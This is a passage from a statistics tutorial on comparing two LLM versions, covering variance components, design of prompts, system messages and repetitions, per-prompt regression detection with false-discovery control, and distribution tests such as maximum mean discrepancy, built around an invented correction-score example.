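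The interval is wide because Gringras's calculation used only five models. The method required results for every model on every benchmark, and the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, had no usable results on one of them. Collecting more answers from the same five models would measure those models more precisely but would reveal little more about how much models in general differ. If models' true safety scores follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five of them has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate.

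Reasonable changes to the analysis also changed the coefficient substantially. It rose to 0.58 when Gringras left out the benchmark on agreeing with users, and fell to 0 when Gringras restored some excluded data. A mixed model that could include Gemini despite its missing results gave 0.37. The intervals for all three estimates included zero.

Hung's main analysis also used five models, but its signal is less fragile because it comes from how the models differ across 15 outcomes. That gives $(5-1)(15-1) = 56$ degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for differences in the models' overall safety scores. Even so, another five models could have different profiles.

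### Why two versions are not enough

The company has only two versions, so it can't usefully estimate the variance between versions. The variance of 6.2 and 5.8 is 0.08, so the standard deviation is 0.28. With one degree of freedom, the 95% interval for that standard deviation extends from about 0.13 to 9, nearly the whole scale, even with no measurement error. This uncertainty would carry over to a generalizability coefficient for versions.

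A low coefficient could also mislead the company, because the coefficient falls when the true differences between versions are small, even if the test is just as precise. Suppose measurement error gives each version's average a variance of 0.0075, as in the first two rows of the table of standard errors. If the true variance between versions is 0.08, the coefficient is 0.91. If it is 0.005, the coefficient is 0.40.

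The company doesn't need this variance anyway. It cares only about versions A and B, so it can treat version as a fixed condition and estimate the difference between them, with an interval. Prompts remain random, and two versions are enough to estimate the interaction between prompt and version because each prompt provides its own difference between A and B.

For each of the 40 prompts, the company subtracts A's average from B's. If the variance of these 40 differences is 0.6, the standard error of their average is $\sqrt{0.6/40} \approx 0.12$. The fall of 0.4 is therefore more than three standard errors from zero, and the standard error already includes both sampling noise and the version-by-prompt interaction.

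Sampling noise accounts for $2 \times 1.5/15 = 0.2$ of the 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the variance of the true difference across prompts, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.63. If those differences follow a normal distribution around −0.4, B corrects users less plainly than A on roughly three-quarters of the prompts and more plainly on the rest.

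## Choosing how many prompts, system messages and repetitions

Before running a full comparison, the company can run a small pilot, estimate the variances, and predict how precise larger tests would be. This is called a *decision study* in generalizability theory. In the running example, spreading 600 answers over ten system messages gives about half the standard error of collecting all 600 under one message, if the claim is about system messages in general.

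### Two ways to spend 600 answers

Suppose that a new pilot, with several system messages, gives these invented variances for the correction score: 0.40 for the version-by-prompt interaction, 0.05 for version by system message, 0.20 for the three-way interaction and 1.50 for sampling noise. With $P$ prompts, $S$ system messages and $R$ repetitions, the earlier formula for the variance of the difference between A and B becomes

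$$2\left(\frac{0.40}{P} + \frac{0.05}{S} + \frac{0.20}{PS} + \frac{1.50}{PSR}\right)$$

The company can afford 600 answers per version. It could use 60 prompts and one system message, with ten repetitions:

$$\sqrt{2\,(0.0067 + 0.0500 + 0.0033 + 0.0025)} \approx 0.35$$

Or it could use the same 60 prompts under ten system messages, once each:

$$\sqrt{2\,(0.0067 + 0.0050 + 0.0003 + 0.0025)} \approx 0.17$$

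The verdict on a fall of 0.4 depends on the design and on the claim:

| Design | Claim | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts, 1 message, 10 repetitions | System messages in general | 0.35 | −1.09 to 0.29 |
| 60 prompts, 10 messages, 1 repetition | System messages in general | 0.17 | −0.73 to −0.07 |
| 60 prompts, 1 message, 10 repetitions | That message only | 0.16 | −0.71 to −0.09 |
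| Either, treating all answers as independent | Unclear | 0.07 | −0.54 to −0.26 |

For the general claim, the first design can't rule out a rise, while the second supports a fall. The first design is enough if the company only wants to know about its own message, because the 0.05 term then no longer applies. The fall looks almost certain in the last row only because that row leaves out every interaction.

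These figures also give the chance of detecting a real change. If B's true score is 0.4 points lower across system messages in general, the first design would produce an interval that excludes zero about 20% of the time, and the second about 65%.

With one repetition and a fixed number of answers, the last two terms stay the same, and the sum of the first two is smallest when they are equal. That happens when $P/S = 0.40/0.05 = 8$, so the ideal would be about 69 prompts and 9 system messages, which is close to the second design.

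*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a good introduction to these calculations. It treats a test's questions as a sample from a larger population and separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to one question. Applying this approach to the differences between A and B on each of the 60 prompts gives 0.16 for the first design. That figure is correct for the one system message tested, but it leaves out variation between system messages because the analysis covers only questions and repeated answers.

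### Small variances that hardly shrink

The version-by-system variance is the smallest of the four, yet it accounts for 80% of the uncertainty in the first design, because averaging divides each of the other three by at least 60 and this one by only 1. Variance shares can therefore be a poor guide to what the company should collect more of.

Messing found a similar effect in a test with 200 MMLU questions, three models and five wordings. Wording and its interaction with the model accounted for only about 2% of the variance in single answers. But the usual standard error, calculated from the spread across questions under one wording, was on average 57% smaller than one that also included variation between wordings.

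The usual 95% intervals still contained each model's average over all wordings 93% of the time, because wording had little effect on two of the three models. Intervals that are too narrow matter more when two models score almost the same. The 57% may also be largely due to one prompt. If the five wordings included the faulty one that Messing left out of the MMLU analysis described earlier, the usual standard error would be less misleading with sound prompts.

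Messing also simulated three ways of allocating the same MMLU budget. Two used a single prompt wording, with one or three repetitions, and their error stopped falling once they had used all 200 questions. The third used the rest of its budget to test more wordings, which roughly halved the error.

### What a pilot can predict

Messing recommends three sizes of pilot. The smallest has 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions (180 calls). It costs less than a dollar but shows only which source of variation is largest. The second has 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions (450 calls), and gives usable estimates of the variances. The third adds at least one more judge model on part of the data, to produce intervals that contain the true value nearly as often as they should.

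To test this advice, Messing used a pilot of 4,050 calls, taken from a 54,000-call study in which models judged the ideology of texts, to predict the precision of the whole study. The predicted variance was within 5.8% of the full result when the models chose between two texts, but 25.5% too low when they rated texts from 1 to 5. Both predictions ranked the sources of variation correctly. These results are encouraging, but the test wasn't independent because the full study included the pilot's data.

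The company needs to pilot both versions to estimate the interactions. For example, a pilot with 30 prompts, five system messages and two repetitions of each combination would take 300 answers from each version.

If B is not available yet, the company could use the variances from an earlier version change, but these may be far off. Messing simulated applying estimates from a precise model to a noisier one, and from a noisier model to a precise one. The predicted variances were wrong by 55% to 59% in the first case and 127% to 154% in the second. The predictions were still right about the best single improvement in about nine cases out of ten.

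The number of system messages limits a pilot's accuracy most. Messing reports that estimates of prompt sensitivity from three wordings are biased by less than 4%, but this is an average over many simulated pilots, and any single pilot can miss by much more. With five system messages, the version-by-system variance is as uncertain as the variance that Gringras's study estimated from five models. In the running example, the pilot predicts a standard error of 0.17, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.32, even if the pilot measured every other variance perfectly.

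The company should therefore use the pilot for planning and recalculate the standard error from the main data, which have ten messages. Messing instead puts the pilot's variances into the final interval. That is the only option if the main run uses a single wording or message, because its data can't show how much other wordings or messages would change the result.

Messing warns that machine-written variants may understate prompt sensitivity, and this applies to pilots too. If a model wrote the company's system messages, the pilot could lead the company to use too few of them and predict too small a standard error. Messages written by real deployers, or at least by several people working separately, are a better basis for the estimate.

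### Are repetitions worth buying?

Messing advises against running many repetitions, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends averaging many answers to each question. Their advice differs mainly because Messing's projections are for a single average score, while Wang's figures are for a difference between two models.

Wang divides the uncertainty into *prediction noise*, the sampling noise in answers to a fixed question, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Data noise is large in a single model's score because some questions are much harder than others. When two models answer the same questions, most of the effect of difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores, but prediction noise remains and can be the larger part of the uncertainty.

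Messing's MMLU figures fit this explanation. Based on them, with one wording and one answer per question, sampling noise contributes 20% of the variance of one model's average but 48% of the variance of the difference between two models. Repetitions would therefore help a comparison much more than they would help a single score.

For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimated the smallest statistically significant difference between two models that each solve about half of the problems. It is about 12 percentage points with one answer per problem and no pairing of the models' results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per problem lowers it to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

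The gain from averaging can be larger still. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, prediction noise had about twice the standard error of data noise. The ratio was about six in a comparison of two training runs that began from the same model, tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Averaging 36 answers per problem in that comparison would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per problem. Closely related models tend to find the same problems hard, so averaging may also help this much when comparing successive versions from one maker.

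But Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, and did not measure the effect of rewording separately. Which kind of noise is larger also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. So the company can't assume which will be larger for the correction score.

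For its own system message, the company can calculate what repetitions would achieve. The version-by-prompt and three-way variances then add up to 0.60:

| Prompts | Repetitions | Answers per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.14 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.08 |

If the set can't grow beyond 60 prompts, the first few repetitions of each prompt help a lot, but repetitions beyond ten are almost useless. If new prompts are available, 600 prompts with one answer each are far better than 60 prompts with ten answers each.

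A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of repetitions when prompts cost money to write. If preparing one prompt costs $c$ times as much as one further answer from each version, the number is

$$R = \sqrt{c \times \frac{1.50}{0.60}}$$

If a new prompt costs as much as 40 pairs of answers because someone has to write and check it, the company should use ten repetitions. If it costs no more than one pair because it comes from stored conversations, one or two repetitions are enough. Even then, a few prompts need repeated answers to estimate the variances, as noted earlier.

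There is no number of repetitions that suits every test. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how often models recommend brands, and first published fixed recommendations for the number of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they rested on synthetic data. The corrected analysis uses the rule

$$n = \frac{4 \times \text{variance of repeated answers}}{\text{variance between the items being compared}}$$

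which gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.80. Five runs were more than enough to distinguish 250 different questions, with a coefficient of 0.96. For five versions of one question about gifts, the coefficient was only 0.27. That figure implies about 54 runs, but its 95% interval extends from 0 to 0.52, so the requirement could be anything from 19 runs upwards. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the method, which is part of a product sold by an affiliated company, though these results argue against a simple product claim.

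Claims about individual prompts need more repetitions than claims about an average. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, at various temperatures, and recorded whether the model usually refused. A single answer matched the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it for 95%. The match with a fresh set of answers would probably be a little lower, because each small sample was part of the 20.

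### How many wordings

Three wordings of one situation are less informative than three situations. The calculations so far treat every prompt as a separate situation. Suppose the 60 prompts are 20 situations with three wordings each, and the version-by-prompt variance of 0.40 splits into 0.25 from the situation and 0.15 from the wording. The first term in the formula then rises from 0.0067 to $0.25/20 + 0.15/60 = 0.015$. With ten system messages, the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.21, and the interval around a fall of 0.4 now just includes zero. If new situations are as easy to write as new wordings, the company should write new situations.

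Some tests have a fixed set of questions, so only the wordings can increase. ReliableEval, the method that Lior and colleagues developed, estimates how many are necessary:

1. The tester chooses an acceptable error and a probability of meeting it. Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, with a probability of at least 0.9.
2. A reference model takes the whole test many times, with a new random combination of wording and layout each time. They used 100 combinations.
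3. The tester draws small groups of these results and compares each group's average and variance with those of all 100.
4. The smallest group size that stays within the acceptable error often enough is the number to use for every model.

The number of combinations needed differed between models and between tests. A small Llama model needed more than a larger one, so the number needed for a small model may be a safe upper limit for a larger one. Lior and colleagues checked this with only one pair of related models.

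The method underestimates how many combinations a tester needs, which matters mainly when that number is large. It compares each group with the same 100 results the group was drawn from, so a group of all 100 would show no error. By a simple calculation for the average, the method would give about 50 combinations when a tester needs 100, and nine when a tester needs ten.

Its target is also the average score of one model. The company wants the difference between A and B, so it should run both versions on the 100 combinations and apply the same steps to B's score minus A's. An error of 0.01 would be needlessly strict on a scale from 0 to 10.

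How much the wordings differ matters as well as their number. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, applied ReliableEval with up to ten versions of each of 222 questions. The model Qwen3 14B wrote all but three of the 2,131 prompts. It repeatedly failed to reword two questions, so a fixed rule swapped capitalized words joined by "and". Such a swap changes a question much less than a different person's phrasing would, so a count of ten wordings can overstate a test's variety.

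### Testing many wordings without testing every combination

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a way to estimate a model's accuracy under 100 prompt templates without running every question under every template. Their method, PromptEval, chooses a small share of the combinations so that each template and each question appears about equally often. In its simplest form, it then estimates an ease $\theta_i$ for each template and a difficulty $\beta_j$ for each question, and predicts the missing results from

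$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated how scores varied across 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as two ordinary runs, or 2% of what running every template would require. It estimated the low and high ends of the range as well as the average. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 5th percentile as the score someone inexperienced at writing prompts might get, and the 95th as the score an expert might get.

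The formula assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder in the same way, apart from the curve's shape, so it can't represent a template that helps with some questions and hurts with others. That may be acceptable for multiple-choice layouts, but the company already expects an encouraging system message to soften replies about a business plan more than replies about a dose.

The company can still borrow the balanced choice of combinations and use ordinary averages. For example, it could write 300 prompts and 20 system messages, and run each prompt under two of the messages so that every message gets 30 prompts. Both versions must receive the same combinations. This takes 600 answers per version, as before, but the standard error is

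$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.40}{300} + \frac{0.05}{20} + \frac{0.20}{600} + \frac{1.50}{600}\right)} \approx 0.12$$

The chance of detecting a true fall of 0.4 rises from 65% to about 93%. But the company has to prepare 300 prompts, and it can't use this design to learn how each prompt behaves under every system message.

### Adding judges instead of answers

In Messing's study of safety ratings, the choice of judge mattered far more than the wording of the instructions. Three judge models labelled 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. Most answers were clearly safe, but the judges disagreed about which borderline answers were safe. This item-by-judge interaction accounted for 44% of the variance, as mentioned earlier, while the interaction between item and wording accounted for only about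 4%.

Messing predicts that using three judges and three wordings, without repetitions, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only 3% more.

That improvement is small for nine times the cost. If all the error came from the choice of answers, labelling nine times as many would cut it by two-thirds. Extra judges are therefore most useful when a test can't have more items, or when its users doubt the judge. Even then, averaging three judges with the same bias doesn't remove it.

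Comparing versions doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. If a judge scores every answer half a point too low, the error affects A and B equally and cancels out. But A and B write different answers, and a judge may score one of them unusually high or low without doing the same to the other. The company should have a second judge score part of the pilot to find out how large these differences are.

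### Stopping when the result is precise enough

The company can decide how many answers to collect as the results come in. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating models on software tasks, recommends starting with a modest number of runs and continuing until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. The company could, for example, stop when the standard error falls to 0.12.

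That standard error has to include the interactions. If the company calculated it from repeated answers alone, it would reach 0.12 with only about 210 answers, even if they all came from one prompt. Each new batch should therefore add prompts and system messages as well as answers. The company should stop when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the difference turns out to be. If A and B were the same, and the company checked after every batch and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero, it would declare a change far more often than 5% of the time.

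## Finding which prompts a new version answers differently

The company in the invented example has good evidence that version B scores about 0.4 points lower than A on average, and that the difference varies from prompt to prompt. It may also want to know which prompts changed, because a softer correction matters more when a user has misread a dose than when they have named the wrong capital of Australia. The average can't show which prompts changed, and increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. The company needs several answers to each prompt from both versions, a test that allows for each prompt's own sampling noise, a correction for testing many prompts at once, and fresh answers to confirm the result.

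### One answer from each version

The simplest method is to ask each version every question once and list the questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Engineers call these *negative flips*. Chance alone produces many of them. Suppose both versions have an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. On average, 16 questions will look like losses and another 16 like gains, although nothing has changed. This method can also miss real changes. If the success rate on a question falls from 95% to 60%, both versions will still answer it correctly 57% of the time.

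Greedy decoding makes the answers repeatable but doesn't solve this problem. On a multiple-choice question, a greedy answer shows only which option the version gives the highest probability. A drop in that option's probability from 51% to 49% can change the answer, even though a much larger drop, from 95% to 60%, can't.

Early work on negative flips relied on single answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in many updates of small open models, at rates of more than 60% in the worst cases. They were more frequent when the new model was only slightly better overall. They were also common in summarization, where any small drop in a continuous score counts as a flip. A correction score from 0 to 10 would have the same problem. *MUSCLE* also trained an adapter, a small addition to the new model, to preserve the old model's right answers. The adapter cut negative flips by about 40% in an update from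 Llama 1 to Llama 2.

### An index from psychotherapy

Psychologists have a similar problem when they ask whether a particular patient has improved. A therapy can help patients on average while some get worse, and a patient's score on a questionnaire varies even without treatment. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed the *Reliable Change Index* to decide whether one patient's change is larger than measurement error would explain:

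$$\text{RCI} = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{before}}^2 + SE_{\text{after}}^2}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the patient hasn't changed and the errors follow a normal distribution, the index falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

The usual form of the index applies one standard error to every patient. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, describe this as a known limitation. In simulations, this value was often too small for people with mid-range scores, so the index indicated changes that had not happened. It was too large for people with extreme scores, so the index missed real changes.

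### Two thousand questions, ten answers each

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to language models, with questions in place of patients. The study used 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, and collected ten answers to each from four small open models at temperature 0.7. The score for a question was the share of its ten answers that were right. These are the results for the two updates:

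| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Standard error of a difference | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Questions flagged as improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions flagged as worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Small gains in the average (1.6 and 2.8 points) therefore came with many flagged changes in each direction. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse only at law.

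Cacioli also compared the index with single greedy answers from the two Llama models. The greedy answers did not change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index flagged. They changed on 329 questions in total, and the index did not flag 83 (25%) of these. Cacioli describes this as the greedy comparison falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of the questions that the index counted as unchanged.

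The 42% is a miss rate only if the index is right about which questions changed, and for Llama it often can't be.

### Why the index flags too many questions

The standard error of 0.085 is an average over all 2,000 questions. Both Llama models were always right or always wrong on 52% of them, and those questions contribute no measured noise, so they pull the average down. For a question that both versions answer correctly half the time, the true standard error with ten answers each is

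$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.22$$

The index flags a shift larger than $1.96 \times 0.085 \approx 0.17$. The share of right answers out of ten changes in steps of 0.1, so a difference of two right answers is enough to trigger a flag. If nothing has changed, chance alone triggers a flag on 50% of such questions, ten times the intended rate. At a success rate of 90%, it still does so on about 24%.

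Cacioli acknowledges that one standard error doesn't fit all questions but considers it cautious, because using a separate value for each level of difficulty flagged even more questions. But that result doesn't establish that a single value is cautious. Very easy and very hard questions have little noise, so separate values would flag more of them, and the total could rise even if the flags on questions of medium difficulty became more accurate.

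Cacioli used a permutation test, which shuffles version labels, to check whether the counts were higher than chance would produce. Llama improved on 321 questions and got worse on 270, and both numbers exceeded 229, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, the 95th percentile was 299. Its 306 improvements exceeded that, but its 254 deteriorations did not, so Cacioli concludes that chance could explain the number of deteriorations.

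The test appears to have swapped the labels on each question's ten answers as a block, so it probably didn't measure sampling noise. If a question went from two right answers to eight, the swap makes it go from eight to two, and the index flags it either way, so only the direction of the change is random. With 560 flagged Qwen questions, about 280 would then count as improved on average, with a 95th percentile of about 299, which matches the reported figure. Since 306 of the 560 had improved, the other 254 were necessarily fewer than half. The result therefore can't show whether those questions really got worse.

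The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The 321 and 270 changed questions add up to 591, but the percentages in the table above correspond to 220 and 206, or 426 in total. The threshold of 229 fits the total of 426, and neither 220 nor 206 exceeds that threshold.

Many of the changes must still be real. A rough calculation from the published standard error suggests that noise alone would cause at most about 200 of the 2,000 Llama questions to be flagged, less than half of either total. About 300 questions shifted by at least four answers out of ten, and noise would explain at most about 35 of those. The evidence for Qwen is stronger, because the median shift among its flagged questions was nine answers out of ten. Cacioli's main conclusion, that a small gain can hide large changes in both directions, is therefore sound, but the list of changed Llama questions is not reliable enough to justify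 acting on any single question in it.

### Fifty answers and a separate test for each question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a better method on three commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and applied Fisher's exact test to each question separately. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large would be if both versions had the same success rate. It uses only the right and wrong answers to that question, so it doesn't need a standard error from easier or harder questions.

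With 900 tests at the usual 5% level, dozens could look significant by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged questions that have not changed. They also required a shift of at least 20 percentage points before counting a question as changed:

| Update | Test | Change in average | Improved | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
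| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, even when the average rose. The shares would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong. Even with 50 answers, the results for up to a quarter of the questions in a test remained inconclusive.

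These data also give a fairer estimate of how many changes single answers miss. The three pairs of versions had 457 reliable changes in total. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per version at random, 232 of those changes (51%) showed no flip, and 18 showed a flip in the wrong direction. Of 175 apparent losses, only 87 were reliable.

Xu and Wu shuffled individual answers within each question, which measures sampling noise, and found that the 95th percentile of false changes was zero in every comparison. Their conclusion that every flagged change is above the noise floor is too strong. When no question has changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to flag nothing at least 95% of the time, which guarantees a 95th percentile of zero. When many questions have changed, up to about 5% of the flagged ones may still be false, or roughly 23 of the 457 flagged here.

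The study also didn't interleave the three models or rerun any of them, so it can't rule out a change in the service. The 3.9-point fall in instruction following shrank to 0.04 when the scorer ignored small differences in format, so Sol's answers to many of those questions may have changed only in how exactly they kept to the required format.

### Applying this to the correction score

For each of 40 prompts, the company has 15 answers from each version. With an average sampling variance of 1.5, the standard error of the difference on one prompt is $\sqrt{2 \times 1.5/15} \approx 0.45$. Answers about a flawed business plan may vary more than answers about Sydney, so using 0.45 for every prompt would repeat Cacioli's mistake. A t-test on each prompt's own 30 answers avoids this.

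The company then has 40 p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the versions behave alike on that prompt.) If nothing had changed, about two would fall below 0.05 by chance. For the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the company sorts them from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with $0.05 \times k/40$, and finds the last one that is below its limit. It flags that prompt and all those before it. Suppose these are the five smallest:

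| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.00625 |

If the remaining p-values are also above their limits, the company flags only three prompts, even though all five p-values in the table are below 0.05. Running the same steps on A and its rerun should flag almost no prompts.

A *hierarchical model* is useful for estimating how much each prompt changed. It treats the prompts as related, so an extreme result on one of them moves towards the average of all. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a model of this kind for right and wrong answers, in which each prompt has its own probability of a right answer, drawn from a common distribution. The company can do the same with differences in correction scores. It found earlier that the differences on its 40 prompts had a variance of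 0.6, of which 0.2 was sampling noise and 0.4 was real. If B scored 2.2 points lower than A on the business plan, the model's estimate is

$$-0.4 + \frac{0.4}{0.6}\,\big(-2.2 - (-0.4)\big) = -1.6$$

with a 95% interval from about −2.3 to −0.9. This calculation assumes that the true differences follow a normal distribution and that every prompt is equally noisy. More elaborate models can drop both assumptions.

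The company should then collect fresh answers to the flagged prompts from both versions, since the original answers exaggerate the change, as they do for prompts chosen because they separated two earlier versions. New wordings of the same situations are also worth including. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. In nearly all the model families it covered, updates lost many more correct judgements under one prompt than under another. A change that appears under only one wording of the business plan may not affect many users.

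Fresh data matter even more if the company looks for a pattern, such as B being gentler whenever users are proud of their work. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods in which a language model searches for patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. When they used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, with a correction for the number of tests, the false share fell to around their target of 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. They studied patterns within one model, but a search for differences between versions carries the same risk.

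### Predicting which answers will get worse

Testing every prompt many times takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict which answers an update will make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models, using measures of how certain a model was of its answer and how far the update had shifted its probabilities. No measure was best on every type of task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while shifts in probability more often added useful information on harder mathematics and programming.

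Even the better signals were weak in realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. In random pairs of one question the new model got wrong and one it still got right, the first had lower confidence 82% to 85% of the time. But a company usually doesn't know which live answers were right. On the full set of questions, the figure was only 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

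Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In their clearest successful example, accuracy on a 164-problem programming test rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems, but they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. They identified losses from single greedy answers, so some of those losses may have been tiny shifts in probability.

The signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which providers of closed models may not give. Past updates of other models don't help much either. Among the questions Cacioli could analyse for both families, the correlation between Llama's changes and Qwen's was only 0.11.

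## Testing whether two versions produce the same distribution of answers

Versions with the same average score can still differ in how their answers are spread. To catch such changes, the company can test whether A and B have the same *distribution* of answers, meaning that every possible answer is as likely from one as from the other. The company needs a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are, and a way to find out how large that measure would be if the version had not changed.

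### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares pairs of answers. It uses a *kernel*, a rule that gives every pair a similarity. If two answers from the same version are more alike on average than an answer from A and an answer from B, the versions differ. The squared distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where $k$ is the kernel, $a$ and $a'$ are separate answers from A, $b$ and $b'$ are separate answers from B, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible pairs. When A and B have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

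Suppose a user makes a doubtful claim, and each version responds in these (invented) proportions:

| Version | Agrees | Hedges | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Let the kernel be 1 for two answers in the same category and 0 otherwise. Two answers from A match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. The probability is 0.34 for two answers from B and 0.35 for one from each. The squared distance is therefore $0.38 + 0.34 - 2 \times 0.35 = 0.02$. With this kernel, the squared distance equals the sum of the squared differences between the proportions: $0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

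### The distance between two runs of the same version

The company doesn't know the true proportions, only the answers it has collected. If it collects 50 answers from A and then another 50 from A, the counts will rarely match exactly. Every mismatch adds to the distance, because a square can't be negative. With $n$ answers in each run and true proportions $p_i$, the distance calculated from the observed proportions averages

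$$\frac{2\,(1 - \sum p_i^2)}{n} = \frac{2 \times 0.62}{50} \approx 0.025$$

This is more than the true distance of 0.02 between A and B. About one rerun in twenty would give a distance above 0.076. The company therefore has to compare a raw distance with this noise floor before interpreting it.

The upward bias arises because the calculation compares each answer with itself as well as with the others. Leaving out those pairs gives an unbiased estimate:

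$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(b_i,b_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i,b_j)$$

The corrected estimate averages zero for two runs of the same version, but it is still noisy and can be negative even when the versions differ. For example, if the 50 answers from A and the 50 from B matched the true proportions exactly, the estimate would be −0.006.

### Choosing the kernel

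The kernel determines which differences count. With the matching kernel above, moving 10% of answers from agreeing to hedging counts as much as moving 10% from agreeing to disagreeing. If the kernel instead multiplies two answers' correction scores, the squared distance is the squared difference between the average scores, $(6.2 - 5.8)^2 = 0.16$, so a change in the spread of scores doesn't affect it.

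Some kernels are *universal*, meaning the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. One such kernel equals 1 when two texts match word for word and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, it would reveal any difference, but long answers almost never match exactly, so a small sample may contain no matches.

*Model Equality Testing* got better results from small samples with a *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. This kernel can miss real differences. Suppose one version says "yes, yes" or "no, no" equally often, and another says "yes, no" or "no, yes" equally often. Both versions use each word equally often in each position, so the measured distance between them is zero. The kernel also exaggerates trivial changes, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts everything after it. A kernel based on embeddings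 comes closer to comparing meaning, to the extent that the embeddings capture the trait being tested.

### Energy distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence

*Energy distance* starts from how far apart two answers are instead of how similar they are:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[d(a,b)] - \mathbb{E}[d(a,a')] - \mathbb{E}[d(b,b')]$$

This distance is equivalent to a squared MMD with a suitable kernel. If $d$ is 1 for answers in different categories and 0 otherwise, the distance between A and B is again 0.02. If the company places agreeing at 0, hedging at 1 and disagreeing at 2, the distance is 0.04. If B had moved the same 10% of answers only from agreeing to hedging, it would be 0.02. An ordered scale therefore gives more weight to larger changes of position.

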